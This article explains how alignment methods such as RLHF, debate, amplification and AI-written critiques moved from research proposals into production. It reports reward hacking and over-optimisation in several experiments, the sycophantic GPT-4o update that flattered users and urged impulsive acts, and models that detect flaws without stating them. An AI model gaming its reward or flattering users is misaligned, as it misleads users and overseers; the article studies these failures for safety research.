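# Alignment ideas proposed for future AI systems that later entered production practice

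## What counts as an idea for future systems entering production?

AI alignment is research on making AI systems do what their builders and users intend. Many early authors in the field wrote about machines far more capable than any that existed at the time, and they designed training and testing methods for those machines. Companies now use some of these methods on the chatbots and agents they sell. A method has entered production once a developer uses it to train, test or run a model that it releases or relies on internally, so a successful published experiment is not enough.

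### How a language model reaches its users

Building a language model starts with pre-training. The developer adjusts a neural network until it predicts well which word comes next in a very large body of text, much of it from the internet. The resulting model can continue almost any text, but that is not the same as doing what someone asks. Jan Leike, then a researcher at OpenAI, gave an example of the difference in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022). Asked to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, GPT-3, the company's pre-trained model at the time, might produce theories of gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, as if the request were text from a random web page.

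Post-training turns the text predictor into an assistant or agent. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes an early method, used to train the InstructGPT models. People wrote good answers to prompts that customers had submitted, and GPT-3 learned to imitate those answers. Labellers then compared pairs of the model's outputs, and OpenAI used the comparisons to train a second network, the reward model, to predict which output a labeller would prefer. Finally, OpenAI tuned the language model by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error to raise a score, in this case the reward model's. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It took less than 2% of the computing power and data used for pre-training. According to Heise's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news account of an international scientific review, developers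 increasingly look to post-training for gains in capability.

Before release, the developer tests the model. Some tests measure how useful it is. Dangerous capability tests check whether it could do something that would enable severe harm, whether or not it tends to. In red teaming, people or other models try to make it fail so that the developer can find and fix the failures. The leading developers publish the results in a system card, a document released with the model, and several have a safety framework, a policy that ties particular test results to particular safeguards. Work continues after release. In 2022, OpenAI was reviewing its customers' applications before they went live, filtering unsafe outputs and monitoring for misuse. Developers now layer safeguards across training, deployment and later monitoring so that the failure of any one does less damage. The *International AI Safety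 Report* (2025) calls this strategy defence-in-depth.

A safety method can enter at any of these points, and its drawbacks depend partly on which one. A change to post-training alters the product. OpenAI found that InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on some academic language tasks, a loss it called an alignment tax, and it recovered most of the loss by mixing a little of the original pre-training data into the reinforcement learning. OpenAI said this mattered because developers are less likely to adopt a technique that makes models worse at things people care about. A test leaves the model unchanged, so it requires only staff time and perhaps a delay, at least until somebody has to act on a bad result.

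### Training systems whose work people cannot judge

RLHF works only if the people comparing outputs can tell which one is better. Between about 2014 and 2018, a small group of researchers, most of them at OpenAI, Google or DeepMind by the end of that period, worked on what to do when human evaluators cannot tell.

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) sorted tasks by where the training signal could come from. A program can compute who won a game of Go, and a person can watch someone drive and judge how well they do it. But nobody can confidently judge how good a proposed transit system, an economic policy or the defence of a large computer network is, except perhaps years later. For such tasks, developers tend to fall back on something measurable. They might train a system on how satisfied its users say they are, and a sufficiently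 capable system could then raise its score by keeping up false appearances or manipulating the users. The paper described this mismatch between what people can measure and what they want as a major source of concern about powerful future AI.

Paul Christiano proposed approval-directed agents in December 2014. Such an agent estimates how highly a human overseer would rate each available action after thinking about it at length, and takes the action with the highest estimate, rather than pursuing a goal in the world. Christiano argued that this would make errors milder, because a careless overseer only makes a machine do its job badly, whereas a slightly wrong goal makes a capable machine work against its users. The agent acts only on what looks good both to it and to the overseer, so a weak overseer limits what it can do. Christiano proposed starting with a simple agent and a simple overseer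 and strengthening the two together.

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) divided concerns about AI accidents into five research problems and illustrated each with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase because that lets it clean faster (side effects), or cover a mess so that it no longer sees it (reward hacking). It might put a wet mop in an electrical socket while trying out mopping strategies (unsafe exploration), or carry habits from the office to a factory floor where they are dangerous (distributional shift). The true objective might be how happy the user would be after inspecting the office for several hours, but nobody has time to do that for every training example, so the robot has to learn from easily observed signs such as visible dirt (scalable oversight). Amodei and colleagues thought it unnecessary, and often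 unhelpful, to invoke superintelligence when discussing accidents. Their work still counts as a proposal about future systems because they expected all five problems to matter more as AI systems took on larger roles.

The meaning of "scalable oversight" has since shifted. In 2016 the problem was that people could judge a system's behavior well, but doing so took too many resources to do often. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defined it as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform us on most of the skills a task requires. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, includes both problems. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) applies the term to weaker AI systems that supervise stronger ones.

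The definition matters because RLHF counts as scalable oversight in the 2016 sense but not in the stricter one. A reward model extends a limited number of human judgements to far more outputs than people could read, and Amodei and colleagues had suggested training a model to predict the missing rewards. But RLHF does not help a labeller who cannot tell which of two answers is right. From here on, "scalable oversight" has the stricter meaning of methods that let people supervise AI work they cannot reliably judge unaided, because that meaning is better for deciding whether an adopted method did what its proposers wanted.

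Three proposals from 2018 addressed the stricter problem. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) introduced debate, in which two AI agents answer a question and then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which of them said the most true and useful things. One agent wins exactly when the other loses, so each has reason to expose the other's errors. If one recommends a holiday in Bali, the other can point out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and the first can reply that an expedited service exists. The judge has to assess only the single line of argument that the agents end up contesting, rather than every consideration.

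Irving and colleagues explained the appeal of debate with an analogy from the theory of computation. Let *H* stand for a judge that can make only quick checks, and *q* for a question. If *H* must answer alone, the solvable questions are those in the class P. If a machine proposes an answer *x* and *H* only has to check it, written ∃*x* *H*(*q*, *x*), the class becomes NP. A person rating finished outputs is in this position. If an opponent can then raise any objection *y*, a good answer must survive every objection, written ∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*). Each further round adds a quantifier, and with enough rounds perfect play reaches PSPACE, which computer scientists believe is much larger than NP. The version with one answer and one objection describes a system that points out flaws in answers, and AI-written critiques are its practical descendants.

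The mathematics assumes perfect players and a reliable judge, and *AI Safety via Debate* offers it only as an analogy. Debate also needs lying to be harder than refuting a lie, which the paper treats as something to test case by case. In its one small experiment, which had no human judge, two agents took turns revealing single pixels of a handwritten digit to an image classifier that saw nothing else of the picture. With six pixels, the debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

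In iterated amplification, a person breaks a hard question into subquestions, several copies of the current AI model answer them, and the person combines the answers. The model is then trained to produce the combined result directly, which makes it a better assistant for the next round. Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network. The model learned nearly as fast as one trained on the correct answers, and it needed tens of thousands of worked decompositions, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of examples. But a hand-written algorithm, not a person, broke up the questions, and Christiano and colleagues said their results give no evidence about whether people can break up interesting real-world tasks in this way.

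Recursive reward modelling, proposed by Leike, Krueger and colleagues in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), applies a similar idea to the reward model. People train a first agent on tasks they can judge, and that agent helps them judge the work of a second, more capable one. For example, a user training an agent to write fantasy novels would have assistants summarise the plot, check the grammar and follow how the characters develop. The scheme assumes that evaluating a result is generally easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues considered it an important open question whether small errors by the assistants would grow from one level to the next. They also required that an aligned agent cost no more to train and perform no worse than the alternatives, since otherwise people would have a reason to build unaligned ones.

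### Four stages and a standard of evidence

An idea does not pass from paper to product on a single day. Four dates are worth keeping apart.

1. *Proposal*: the first public statement of the idea together with its safety rationale, meaning a reason drawn from the risks of more capable future systems.
2. *First experiment*: the first published test in which somebody built the thing and measured the result. Toy versions count.
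3. *First documented production use*: the earliest use on a released or internally relied-upon model that the developer itself has confirmed.
4. *Routine use*: the point at which the method is an ordinary part of building or checking successive models at more than one developer. Nobody announces this, so the date is always a judgement.

The evidence for the third stage must be a developer's own statement that it has used the method on such a model. A stated intention to use it is not enough. For example, OpenAI stated on 27 January 2022 that its InstructGPT models, which it described as products of RLHF, had become the default on its API, the paid service through which other companies' software calls its models. It added that this was the first time its alignment research had reached its product. This statement counts as evidence for RLHF. The same announcement mentions filtering pre-training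 data and steering a model's outputs, but only as ideas the company was exploring, so those do not count. Axios also reported the new default, but a news story that relays a company's account adds little independent proof.

A developer's statement is the best evidence of when an idea entered production, but even in a case as clear as InstructGPT, a more exact statement can change the date. OpenAI disclosed in footnotes that it had deployed an earlier version of InstructGPT in January 2021, and that the models then on the API came from a "similar but slightly different training method". An index of models that the company published later listed several of the early ones as trained only by imitation, on human demonstrations and on outputs that labellers had given top marks. Reinforcement learning against a reward model appeared only in a later release.

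Companies say little about how they train their models and don't have to disclose a method when they first use it, so the first documented use gives the latest date at which production use could have begun. The true date may be earlier. For example, some customers had a test version of InstructGPT for a year before it was announced. For the same reason, a lack of documents is weak evidence that nobody uses a method.

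The starting date is hard to set because some of these ideas are older than the worry about future AI. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) brought human comparisons to modern deep learning in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, but they acknowledged that their algorithm follows the same basic approach as papers by Akrour and colleagues from 2012 and 2014. Those earlier papers belonged to ordinary reinforcement learning research, where the method had a practical appeal because people can often recognise good behaviour that they could not write down as a formula. Measuring the time to production from the safety proposal omits this earlier history and leaves open whether companies would have arrived at the method anyway.

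Seven methods have both a safety rationale of this kind and at least some claim to be part of developers' practice. Four involve judging a model's work: learning from human comparisons, AI-written critiques, AI feedback in place of human ratings, and rewards for individual steps of reasoning. The other three are ways of testing a model: dangerous capability tests, red teaming by language models, and audits for hidden goals. The first four all grew out of the problem of oversight. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) still groups AI feedback and step-by-step supervision with amplification and recursive reward modelling as oversight methods.

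Choosing cases because they succeeded makes adoption look like the normal outcome for a safety proposal. It also invites false explanations, since whatever the successes have in common may be just as common among the failures. For example, human comparisons had advocates inside a leading laboratory, but that cannot fully explain why the method caught on. Christiano and Amodei co-wrote the paper on the 2017 experiment and, a year later, the debate and amplification papers, all while at OpenAI. Debate and amplification are scalable oversight protocols, and Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, report no documented case of a leading developer using such protocols in production.

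## How did learning from human comparisons become standard training?

In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind used human comparisons to train neural networks that played video games and moved simulated robots. Five years later, OpenAI trained ChatGPT with essentially the same method. The mathematics had changed little. Most of the work in between went into getting good judgements from people and keeping the model from exploiting bad ones.

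### From a choice to a training signal

Training begins with a language model that can already write passable answers. The model writes two answers to the same prompt, which differ because it picks each word partly at random, and a person chooses the better one. Asking for a choice works better than asking for a rating. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) reports that the team first asked people to rate text from 1 to 10, but two good labellers often used the scale differently. The ratings also drifted during training, because labellers adjusted to whatever the model was currently producing.

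The choices then train the reward model, usually a copy of the language model with a new final layer, which takes in a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, *r*. To turn two such numbers into a prediction about what a person will choose, researchers use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

*P*(A preferred to B) = exp(*r*(A)) / [exp(*r*(A)) + exp(*r*(B))] = 1 / (1 + exp(−[*r*(A) − *r*(B)]))

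Christiano and colleagues compared the formula for predicting a person's choice to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the gap between two ratings gives the chance that one player beats the other. If the reward model gives option A a score of 1.2 and option B a score of 0.4, the gap is 0.8, and the formula predicts that a person will choose A with probability 0.69.

Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices that people actually made look likely. For each comparison it reduces

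loss = −log *P*(chosen answer preferred to the other)

The loss is −log 0.69, or about 0.37, if the person chose A, and 1.17 if the person chose B. Training changes the gap between the scores more than twice as strongly in the second case. The prediction depends only on this gap, so scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would give the same prediction, and developers fix the zero point by convention.

In the last stage, the language model, which researchers call the policy, answers a large number of new prompts. The reward model scores each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Most projects used proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that keeps each update small. Nobody has to read these answers, which is why a few thousand human choices can steer millions of training attempts. The danger is that the policy will find strange text that scores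 well only because the reward model has never seen anything like it. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

*R*(*x*, *y*) = *r*(*x*, *y*) − β log[π(*y*|*x*) / π₀(*y*|*x*)]

*x* is the prompt, *y* is the answer, π is the probability the policy gives that answer, π₀ is the probability the starting model gave it, and β is the strength of the penalty. If training has tripled the probability of answer A, the logarithm is 1.10. With β at 0.1, the penalty is 0.11 and A's reward falls from 1.2 to 1.09. The average of the logarithm over the policy's own answers is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

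The policy that maximises the penalised reward multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by exp(*r*/β), then rescales the results so that they add up to one. In the example, this raises the odds of A over B by a factor of 2.2 if β is 1, and by a factor of almost 3,000 if β is 0.1. With a small β, the rewards therefore almost entirely outweigh the starting model's probabilities. When Ziegler and colleagues removed the penalty in a test that rewarded cheerful writing, the policy produced strings such as "easily easily easily".

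### Preference learning without a safety motive

Researchers had been training machines on human judgements for years for practical reasons. Christiano and colleagues cited a 2009 system called TAMER, which learned a reward function from a human trainer on simple tasks, and a 2011 project in which people trained the controller of a prosthetic limb with feedback. Other groups had used people's preferences to design animations and to evolve pictures online. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues traced their reward modelling to "learning to rank", a technique for ordering search results that can learn from which links people click.

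The drift penalty also came from outside alignment. Ziegler and colleagues took it from two papers by Natasha Jaques and others, a 2017 paper on generating music with rewards based on music theory and a 2019 paper on dialogue.

Earlier systems that learned from human feedback lacked scale. Some learned only while a person was watching, which Christiano and colleagues considered infeasible for Atari games because an agent needs thousands of hours of play. Others assumed that the reward was a simple combination of features a programmer had written by hand. Alignment researchers brought the technique to deep neural networks.

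### Games and simulated robots

Christiano first wrote about the topic in 2015. The simplest plausible way to align an AI system, Christiano thought, was to have people rate its actions by how much they expected to like the consequences, and to train it to produce highly rated actions. But Christiano expected simple versions of this to run into trouble, because consequences are hard to evaluate and a system might behave well during training but later do harm too quickly for anyone to correct it. Iterated amplification was one of the intended remedies. However, most machine learning researchers Christiano spoke to before 2017 thought training on expensive human judgements was impractical, so they had little interest in its deeper problems. Christiano took up RLHF partly to overcome that objection.

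The first project began in 2017, when Christiano joined OpenAI full-time. He considered simulating the human feedback with a program, but Dario Amodei, then his manager, argued that real people would make a more convincing demonstration. In the resulting paper, Christiano and colleagues connected the work to concerns about "misalignment between our values and the objectives of our RL [reinforcement learning] systems".

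Contractors received a description of one or two sentences for each task, then watched pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and picked the clip that showed better behaviour. Each choice took three to five seconds. The agent never saw the true score of the game or task, so the experimenters could use that score to check how much it had learned. On eight simulated robotics tasks, 700 choices were enough to nearly match ordinary reinforcement learning that had access to the true reward. On seven Atari games with 5,500 choices, results were mixed. In the driving game Enduro, the human-trained agent beat the same kind of agent trained on the true score, because people rewarded any progress towards passing another car. In Q\*bert, the human-trained agent never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing.

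The experimenters also taught behaviours for which no reward function existed. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips and land upright from 900 human comparisons, which took less than an hour to make.

Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons would take a person about five hours and cost $36 at the US minimum wage, while the computing for an Atari run would cost about $25. At those prices, cost was no longer much of an objection to using human comparisons, at least for tasks that a person can judge in a few seconds.

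One failure in the same experiments foreshadowed later ones. In one variant, a program that knew the true score replaced the human judges, and the reward model learned only from comparisons gathered at the start of training. The model captured only part of the goal, so some Pong agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and played endless identical rallies. Continuing to collect comparisons on the agent's latest behaviour fixed the problem.

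Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, combined human comparisons with expert demonstrations, as InstructGPT later did. Their agents beat an agent trained only by imitation in seven of nine games and outplayed humans in two, without using the game's score. They too found that the agent sometimes exploited flaws in the reward model.

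### From games to text

Christiano wanted to move to language immediately, because amplification and debate both depend on people and machines explaining things to each other in words. In mid-2017, Alec Radford of OpenAI helped build a prototype on an older type of language model, but it did not look promising enough to scale up. Christiano hoped to finish a language version in the first half of 2018 and a first amplification prototype by the end of that year, but later judged both estimates too short by a factor of about 2.5. Geoffrey Irving, who joined OpenAI in mid-2017 and wanted to move from RLHF to debate, started a larger team on the problem in 2018.

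That team, Ziegler and colleagues, published its results in 2019. They called reward learning for language "important both from a capability and safety perspective", and for safety they named amplification, debate and recursive reward modelling as methods that would need it. They used a version of GPT-2, OpenAI's language model at the time, with 774 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Labellers chose the best of four continuations of each passage from a novel. People preferred the continuations of a model tuned on 5,000 such choices to the original model's 88% of the time when the goal was cheerful text and 86% when it was vivid description.

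Summaries went less well because, after 60,000 choices, the model had learned to copy. Its summaries of news articles consisted of whole sentences from the article 98% of the time. Labellers still preferred them to summaries written by people in 84% of cases, and in 96% of cases for posts from the discussion site Reddit. The instructions told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but did not mention copying, and it is easy to check that a copied sentence is accurate. Ziegler and colleagues concluded that some labellers were probably checking for copying as a shortcut, and that the model had learned what the labellers rewarded instead of what the researchers wanted. However, the researchers judged 29 of 30 copied news summaries accurate, compared with 19 of 30 from a model trained to imitate human summaries.

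A programming error reversed the sign of both the reward and the drift penalty, so the model still wrote fluent English but was trained towards the lowest possible rating. Labellers had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, and the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the prompt was innocent. The researchers were asleep and found out only when training had finished.

Florian Böhm and colleagues, working independently, published a paper the same year in which they also learned a reward function from human ratings of summaries and used it to train a model. RLHF for language would therefore probably have appeared without the alignment researchers, although perhaps later and on smaller models.

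After Irving left for DeepMind, Christiano took over the team, and the follow-up by Stiennon and colleagues mostly improved how the researchers worked with labellers. They collected comparisons in large batches rather than continuously, gave labellers detailed instructions and answered their questions in a shared chat room. Labellers came to agree with the researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another (73%). After training with 64,832 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts, people preferred the summaries from a model with 1.3 billion parameters to human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger that had only imitated human summaries, the figure was 43%. Some of the gain came from length, since people tended to prefer longer summaries, but a larger tuned model with 6.7 billion parameters was still preferred about 65% of the time after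 the researchers corrected for this.

Stiennon and colleagues wrote that they were motivated partly by "longer-term concerns about the misalignment of AI systems". They explained that an invented fact in a summary is easy to spot and does little harm, but that more capable systems would probably make subtler and more dangerous mistakes. Their method still required a lot of computing and labour, with about 320 GPU-days of reinforcement learning for the larger model and thousands of hours of labelling for the comparisons.

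### InstructGPT and ChatGPT

According to Christiano, the summarisation work brought the method close to production quality, and some of the team began applying it to OpenAI's products under Ryan Lowe. They described this work in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). About 40 contractors wrote demonstrations for roughly 13,000 prompts and ranked outputs for 33,000. The language model was then trained on another 31,000 prompts without human labels. To save time, each contractor ranked four to nine answers at once, which yielded 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons per prompt.

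Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model over GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons. They also preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. The safety results were more modest. InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs when told to be respectful, showed no improvement in bias, and was much more toxic than GPT-3 when told to be toxic. Ouyang and colleagues had told labellers to prioritise helpfulness when producing the training data, and to prioritise truthfulness and harmlessness only in the final evaluation.

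OpenAI's researchers described RLHF as "an important building block in several proposals to align superhuman systems". They acknowledged that working on present models meant not directly facing the problems that arise only with superhuman ones, but it gave them evidence from real customers about what worked. They also argued that, because this training cost so little compared with pre-training, aligning existing models was a better investment for OpenAI's customers than building larger ones.

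InstructGPT became the API default in January 2022, but several of the early models there had learned only by imitation, including text-davinci-002, one of OpenAI's main models that year. The anonymous *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* describes how widely people had assumed otherwise; its writer had spent months attributing the model's odd habits to RLHF. Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI's Newest GPT-3 Model?* identifies the next version, text-davinci-003, as the one that OpenAI trained with PPO against a reward model. The January 2022 date therefore holds for training on human ratings in a broad sense, but the first clear evidence of the full method comes from late 2022. The earlier models may still have benefited from the full method indirectly, because they imitated highly rated outputs as well as human demonstrations, and Leike said that those outputs came from a mix of previously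 trained models.

ChatGPT followed in November 2022. In its launch announcement, OpenAI (2022) stated that it had used the same methods as for InstructGPT, with small changes in data collection. Trainers wrote conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant. They then ranked alternative replies from the model, and the company repeated the reinforcement learning several times. OpenAI credited RLHF with substantially reducing harmful and untruthful outputs. It mentioned future systems only to say that it hoped to carry lessons from the release into "the deployment of more capable systems". It did not mention superhuman AI, which Ouyang and colleagues had discussed in March.

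RLHF became routine in 2023, when Meta reported using it for its Llama 2 chat models in July and Google for its first Gemini models in December. It is less certain how much the reinforcement learning itself contributed to ChatGPT's success. Christiano thought its advantage over good imitation training was real but modest, and gave more credit to the chat format and easy public access. His judgement also matters to the dispute over whether RLHF sped up AI development.

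### Optimising the reward model too hard

A reward model is only an estimate of what people prefer, and a policy can score better on that estimate while getting worse at the real task. Stiennon and colleagues showed this by training a series of policies with weaker and weaker drift penalties and asking people to judge the summaries. As the penalty weakened, quality improved at first, then declined while the reward model's scores kept rising. Eventually the reward model tended to give higher scores to the summaries that people liked less.

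Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect more precisely. They replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model, used its choices to train other reward models, and optimised policies against those. Because the gold model could score any output, they could follow the true score throughout. If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score under reinforcement learning follows the curve

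*G*(*d*) = *d*(*a* − *b* log *d*)

where *a* and *b* depend on the size of the reward model and the amount of data behind it. The curve peaks at *d* = exp(*a*/*b* − 1) and returns to its starting value at 2.7 times that distance. Past that point, training has made the model worse than if nobody had trained it at all.

Gao and colleagues also found that the drift penalty, which can keep a policy from moving too far, did not measurably improve the gold score at any given distance. Larger policies performed better overall and showed about the same amount of over-optimisation as smaller ones.

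Some newer methods skip the reward model and adjust the policy directly on the comparisons, but they also over-optimise. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) found that the same curve fitted these methods' results well, with GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold score. Correcting for a preference for long answers did not stop the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

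Nobody yet has a reliable rule for how many comparisons a given amount of optimisation requires. Gao and colleagues could not find a clean relationship with the amount of data, and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) still describes accurate scaling laws as a future goal. Developers therefore have to find the peak by testing, using a measure of quality that the policy has not been trained to satisfy.

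The first version of ChatGPT was long-winded and overused certain phrases. OpenAI attributed this to over-optimisation and to trainers who preferred longer answers because they looked more thorough.

### The sycophantic update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that this behaviour raised safety concerns, including about mental health and emotional over-reliance. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

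OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* covered the company's fuller account of 2 May, reporting that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI said that this and the other changes "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had until then limited sycophancy. On his blog, the software developer Simon Willison highlighted OpenAI's point that several changes, including ones to memory and to the freshness of the data, had each looked beneficial alone but may have caused the problem only in combination. OpenAI called this an early assessment, so the thumbs data may not have been the only cause.

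Unlike the comparisons that trained InstructGPT, thumbs ratings come from users who have no instructions or training as labellers, and who rate a single reply instead of choosing between two. A person who has just received a compliment has little reason to press thumbs-down. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei had described this risk in 2018, warning that a system trained on users' reported satisfaction could learn to manipulate them. Their prediction came partly true with GPT-4o because agreeable replies earned more approval, which did not require the model to plan any manipulation.

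The tests before release failed for a related reason. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, OpenAI had asked its testers to look at tone and style but had not told them to watch for sycophancy. Some still felt that the model was slightly "off". OpenAI went ahead because users had liked the new model in A/B tests, which give some users the new model and others the old one. But users' immediate reactions were close to what the new reward signal had trained the model to win, so the A/B tests could hardly have revealed that it had gone past the peak. OpenAI overrode the testers' concerns, although these were more independent of the reward signal than the A/B results were.

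### Human comparisons beside newer rewards

The same episode led OpenAI to explain how it was training its models by 2025. It still began with a pre-trained model and supervised fine-tuning on ideal responses, as Willison (2025) noted, much as it had for InstructGPT. The reinforcement learning that followed had become more varied. OpenAI said its reward signals took into account whether answers were correct, helpful and safe, whether they followed the Model Spec (its published rules for model behavior), and whether users liked them.

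The biggest change since 2022 is in how developers judge correctness. OpenAI said that year that ChatGPT's reinforcement learning had no source of truth. For much of mathematics and programming, developers can now supply one by having a program compare the final answer with a known solution or run the code against tests, so they no longer need a person to say which of two answers is right. An automatic check takes almost no effort to repeat and does not favour long or flattering answers, although a model can still exploit a badly written test.

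Human comparisons remain useful where no such check exists, such as in judging whether an explanation is clear, a story is good or a reply to someone in distress has the right tone. But AI models working from written principles now make many of these judgements. OpenAI has not disclosed how much weight each signal carries, so outsiders cannot tell how much people's choices shape a current model's behaviour.

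## Do AI-written critiques now help people check models?

AI-written critiques do help people check models' work, mostly in code review. OpenAI developed them for the people who rate answers for RLHF, but in the documented production use, a model comments on proposed software changes before a programmer accepts them.

In RLHF, labellers can penalise only the flaws they notice, and some are easy to miss. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) gave two examples, a bug in a large codebase and a factual error in a long essay. A critic model would point out such errors, as the opponent does in debate. The labeller would then only have to judge whether each objection is right, which is usually easier than finding the error.

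### Planted flaws in summaries

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, tried AI-written critiques at OpenAI on short summaries that answered a question about a text, such as what the setting of a story was. Labellers wrote summaries and critiques, and the team trained language models to imitate both, without reinforcement learning. One summary in their data placed a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that the setting was a video game.

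In the main experiment, labellers listed every flaw they could find in a summary. Some worked alone, while others also saw eight critiques from the model, which they could accept, edit or ignore. The assisted labellers found about 50% more flaws. When the model had written the summary, they found at least one flaw in 78% of cases, compared with 54% for labellers working alone. They also gave these summaries a lower average rating, 4.9 out of 7, compared with 5.6 from labellers working alone.

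People with help might have listed more objections simply because they believed whatever the model wrote. To check, the team had labellers write misleading summaries, each with a deliberate flaw that was hard to spot, and later asked the same writers to review the critiques. Readers found the planted flaw 27% of the time alone and 45% of the time with the model's help. The writers judged 73% of the unassisted critiques valid and 71% of the assisted ones, so the extra objections were about as sound as the rest, though most of them concerned minor flaws.

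Labellers could find nothing wrong with over 30% of the best models' summaries, compared with under 15% for the weakest. Although larger models' summaries were harder to fault, these models more often wrote helpful critiques of their own summaries. If this continued, critics would keep up with the models they check, but Saunders and colleagues saw no strong reason to think it was a fundamental trend.

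OpenAI also tested whether a model's critiques mention every flaw it can detect. They had a model write two summaries in answer to the same question, then chose between them in two ways. The first used the model's own estimate of how likely each summary was to be flawed. The second used the model's written critiques, and a person judged whether each critique was valid and how serious the flaw was. The model's estimates picked better summaries than its critiques did, and the difference did not shrink in larger models. OpenAI concluded that the models could detect some problems that they can't or don't put into words, which is worrying if the aim is to supervise a system that might mislead people.

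Part of the gap may have a more innocent explanation. A model could recognise the writing style of a labeller who often makes mistakes, and so predict a flaw without having found one. The gap was also reversed on addition problems and a reading comprehension test, so it depends on the task.

Summaries were an easy starting point because people understood the task well and needed only about ten minutes for each one. The experiment is therefore better evidence that critiques help people who are not reading carefully than that they help people who find the task too difficult.

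### Training a critic on planted bugs

Two years later, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to computer code. Its critic, CriticGPT, was a GPT-4 model that read a question and ChatGPT's answer, then quoted passages from the answer and commented on them. The study's contractors came from the same pool that rated answers for ChatGPT, and reported a median of five years' experience with Python.

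1. A contractor takes code that ChatGPT has written and inserts a subtle bug. The contractor writes a note explaining the bug, as if they had found it in a review, and checks that an existing critic misses it in at least one of three attempts.
2. The same contractor compares four critiques of the altered code, three written by models and one made from the note. They rate whether each critique mentions the bug, omits other serious problems, complains about trifles or invents problems, and then how good it is overall.
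3. The team trains the critic on the overall ratings by ordinary RLHF, with critiques in place of answers.

The planted bugs address the problem that people rating critiques may also be wrong. Contractors often disagreed about which critique of unaltered code was better, because nobody knew for certain what a good critique should have found. They agreed much more when they had a known bug to look for. Critics trained without planted bugs did far worse.

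A critic also has to balance recall, the share of real bugs it catches, against precision, the share of its comments that are correct. Suppose a program contains ten bugs. A critic that makes twenty comments, eight of them correct, has a recall of 80% and a precision of 40%. A more cautious critic that makes six comments, five of them correct, has a recall of 50% and a precision of 83%. McAleese and colleagues found that longer critiques caught more bugs but were also more likely to contain invented problems and trivial complaints.

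They controlled the balance with a search at the time of use. The search forces the critic to begin a comment by quoting some code, generates four versions, keeps the two that the reward model scores highest, and continues from those for four rounds. Of the 28 critiques this produces, it selects the one with the highest value of

*r* + λ*n*

where *r* is the reward model's score, *n* is the number of passages the critique comments on, and λ is a bonus for each passage. Take a short critique with two comments and a score of 1.0, and a long one with five comments and a score of 0.6. With λ at 0.1 the short critique wins by 1.2 to 1.1, and with λ at 0.2 the long one wins by 1.6 to 1.4. The operator can therefore ask for more coverage or fewer false alarms without retraining the critic.

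### What CriticGPT could and could not find

The fairest test used bugs that ChatGPT had made in ordinary use of the rating pipeline and that an earlier labeller had caught. Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human-written ones 63% of the time, and to ordinary ChatGPT's critiques equally often. On planted bugs, which were closer to what CriticGPT had trained on, they preferred its critiques to those of human reviewers in more than 80% of cases. The human reviewers spent a median of about fifty minutes on each critique, but they made fewer comments and sometimes did not know the software library involved.

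The team also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a labeller had rated flawless, most of which did not involve code. When CriticGPT flagged a problem, a second person reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these cases found a fault that substantially lowered the rating. When second reviewers had no critique, they lowered a flawless rating that much only 6% of the time. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the first covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged. Still, a developer could use such a critic to choose which answers to review again.

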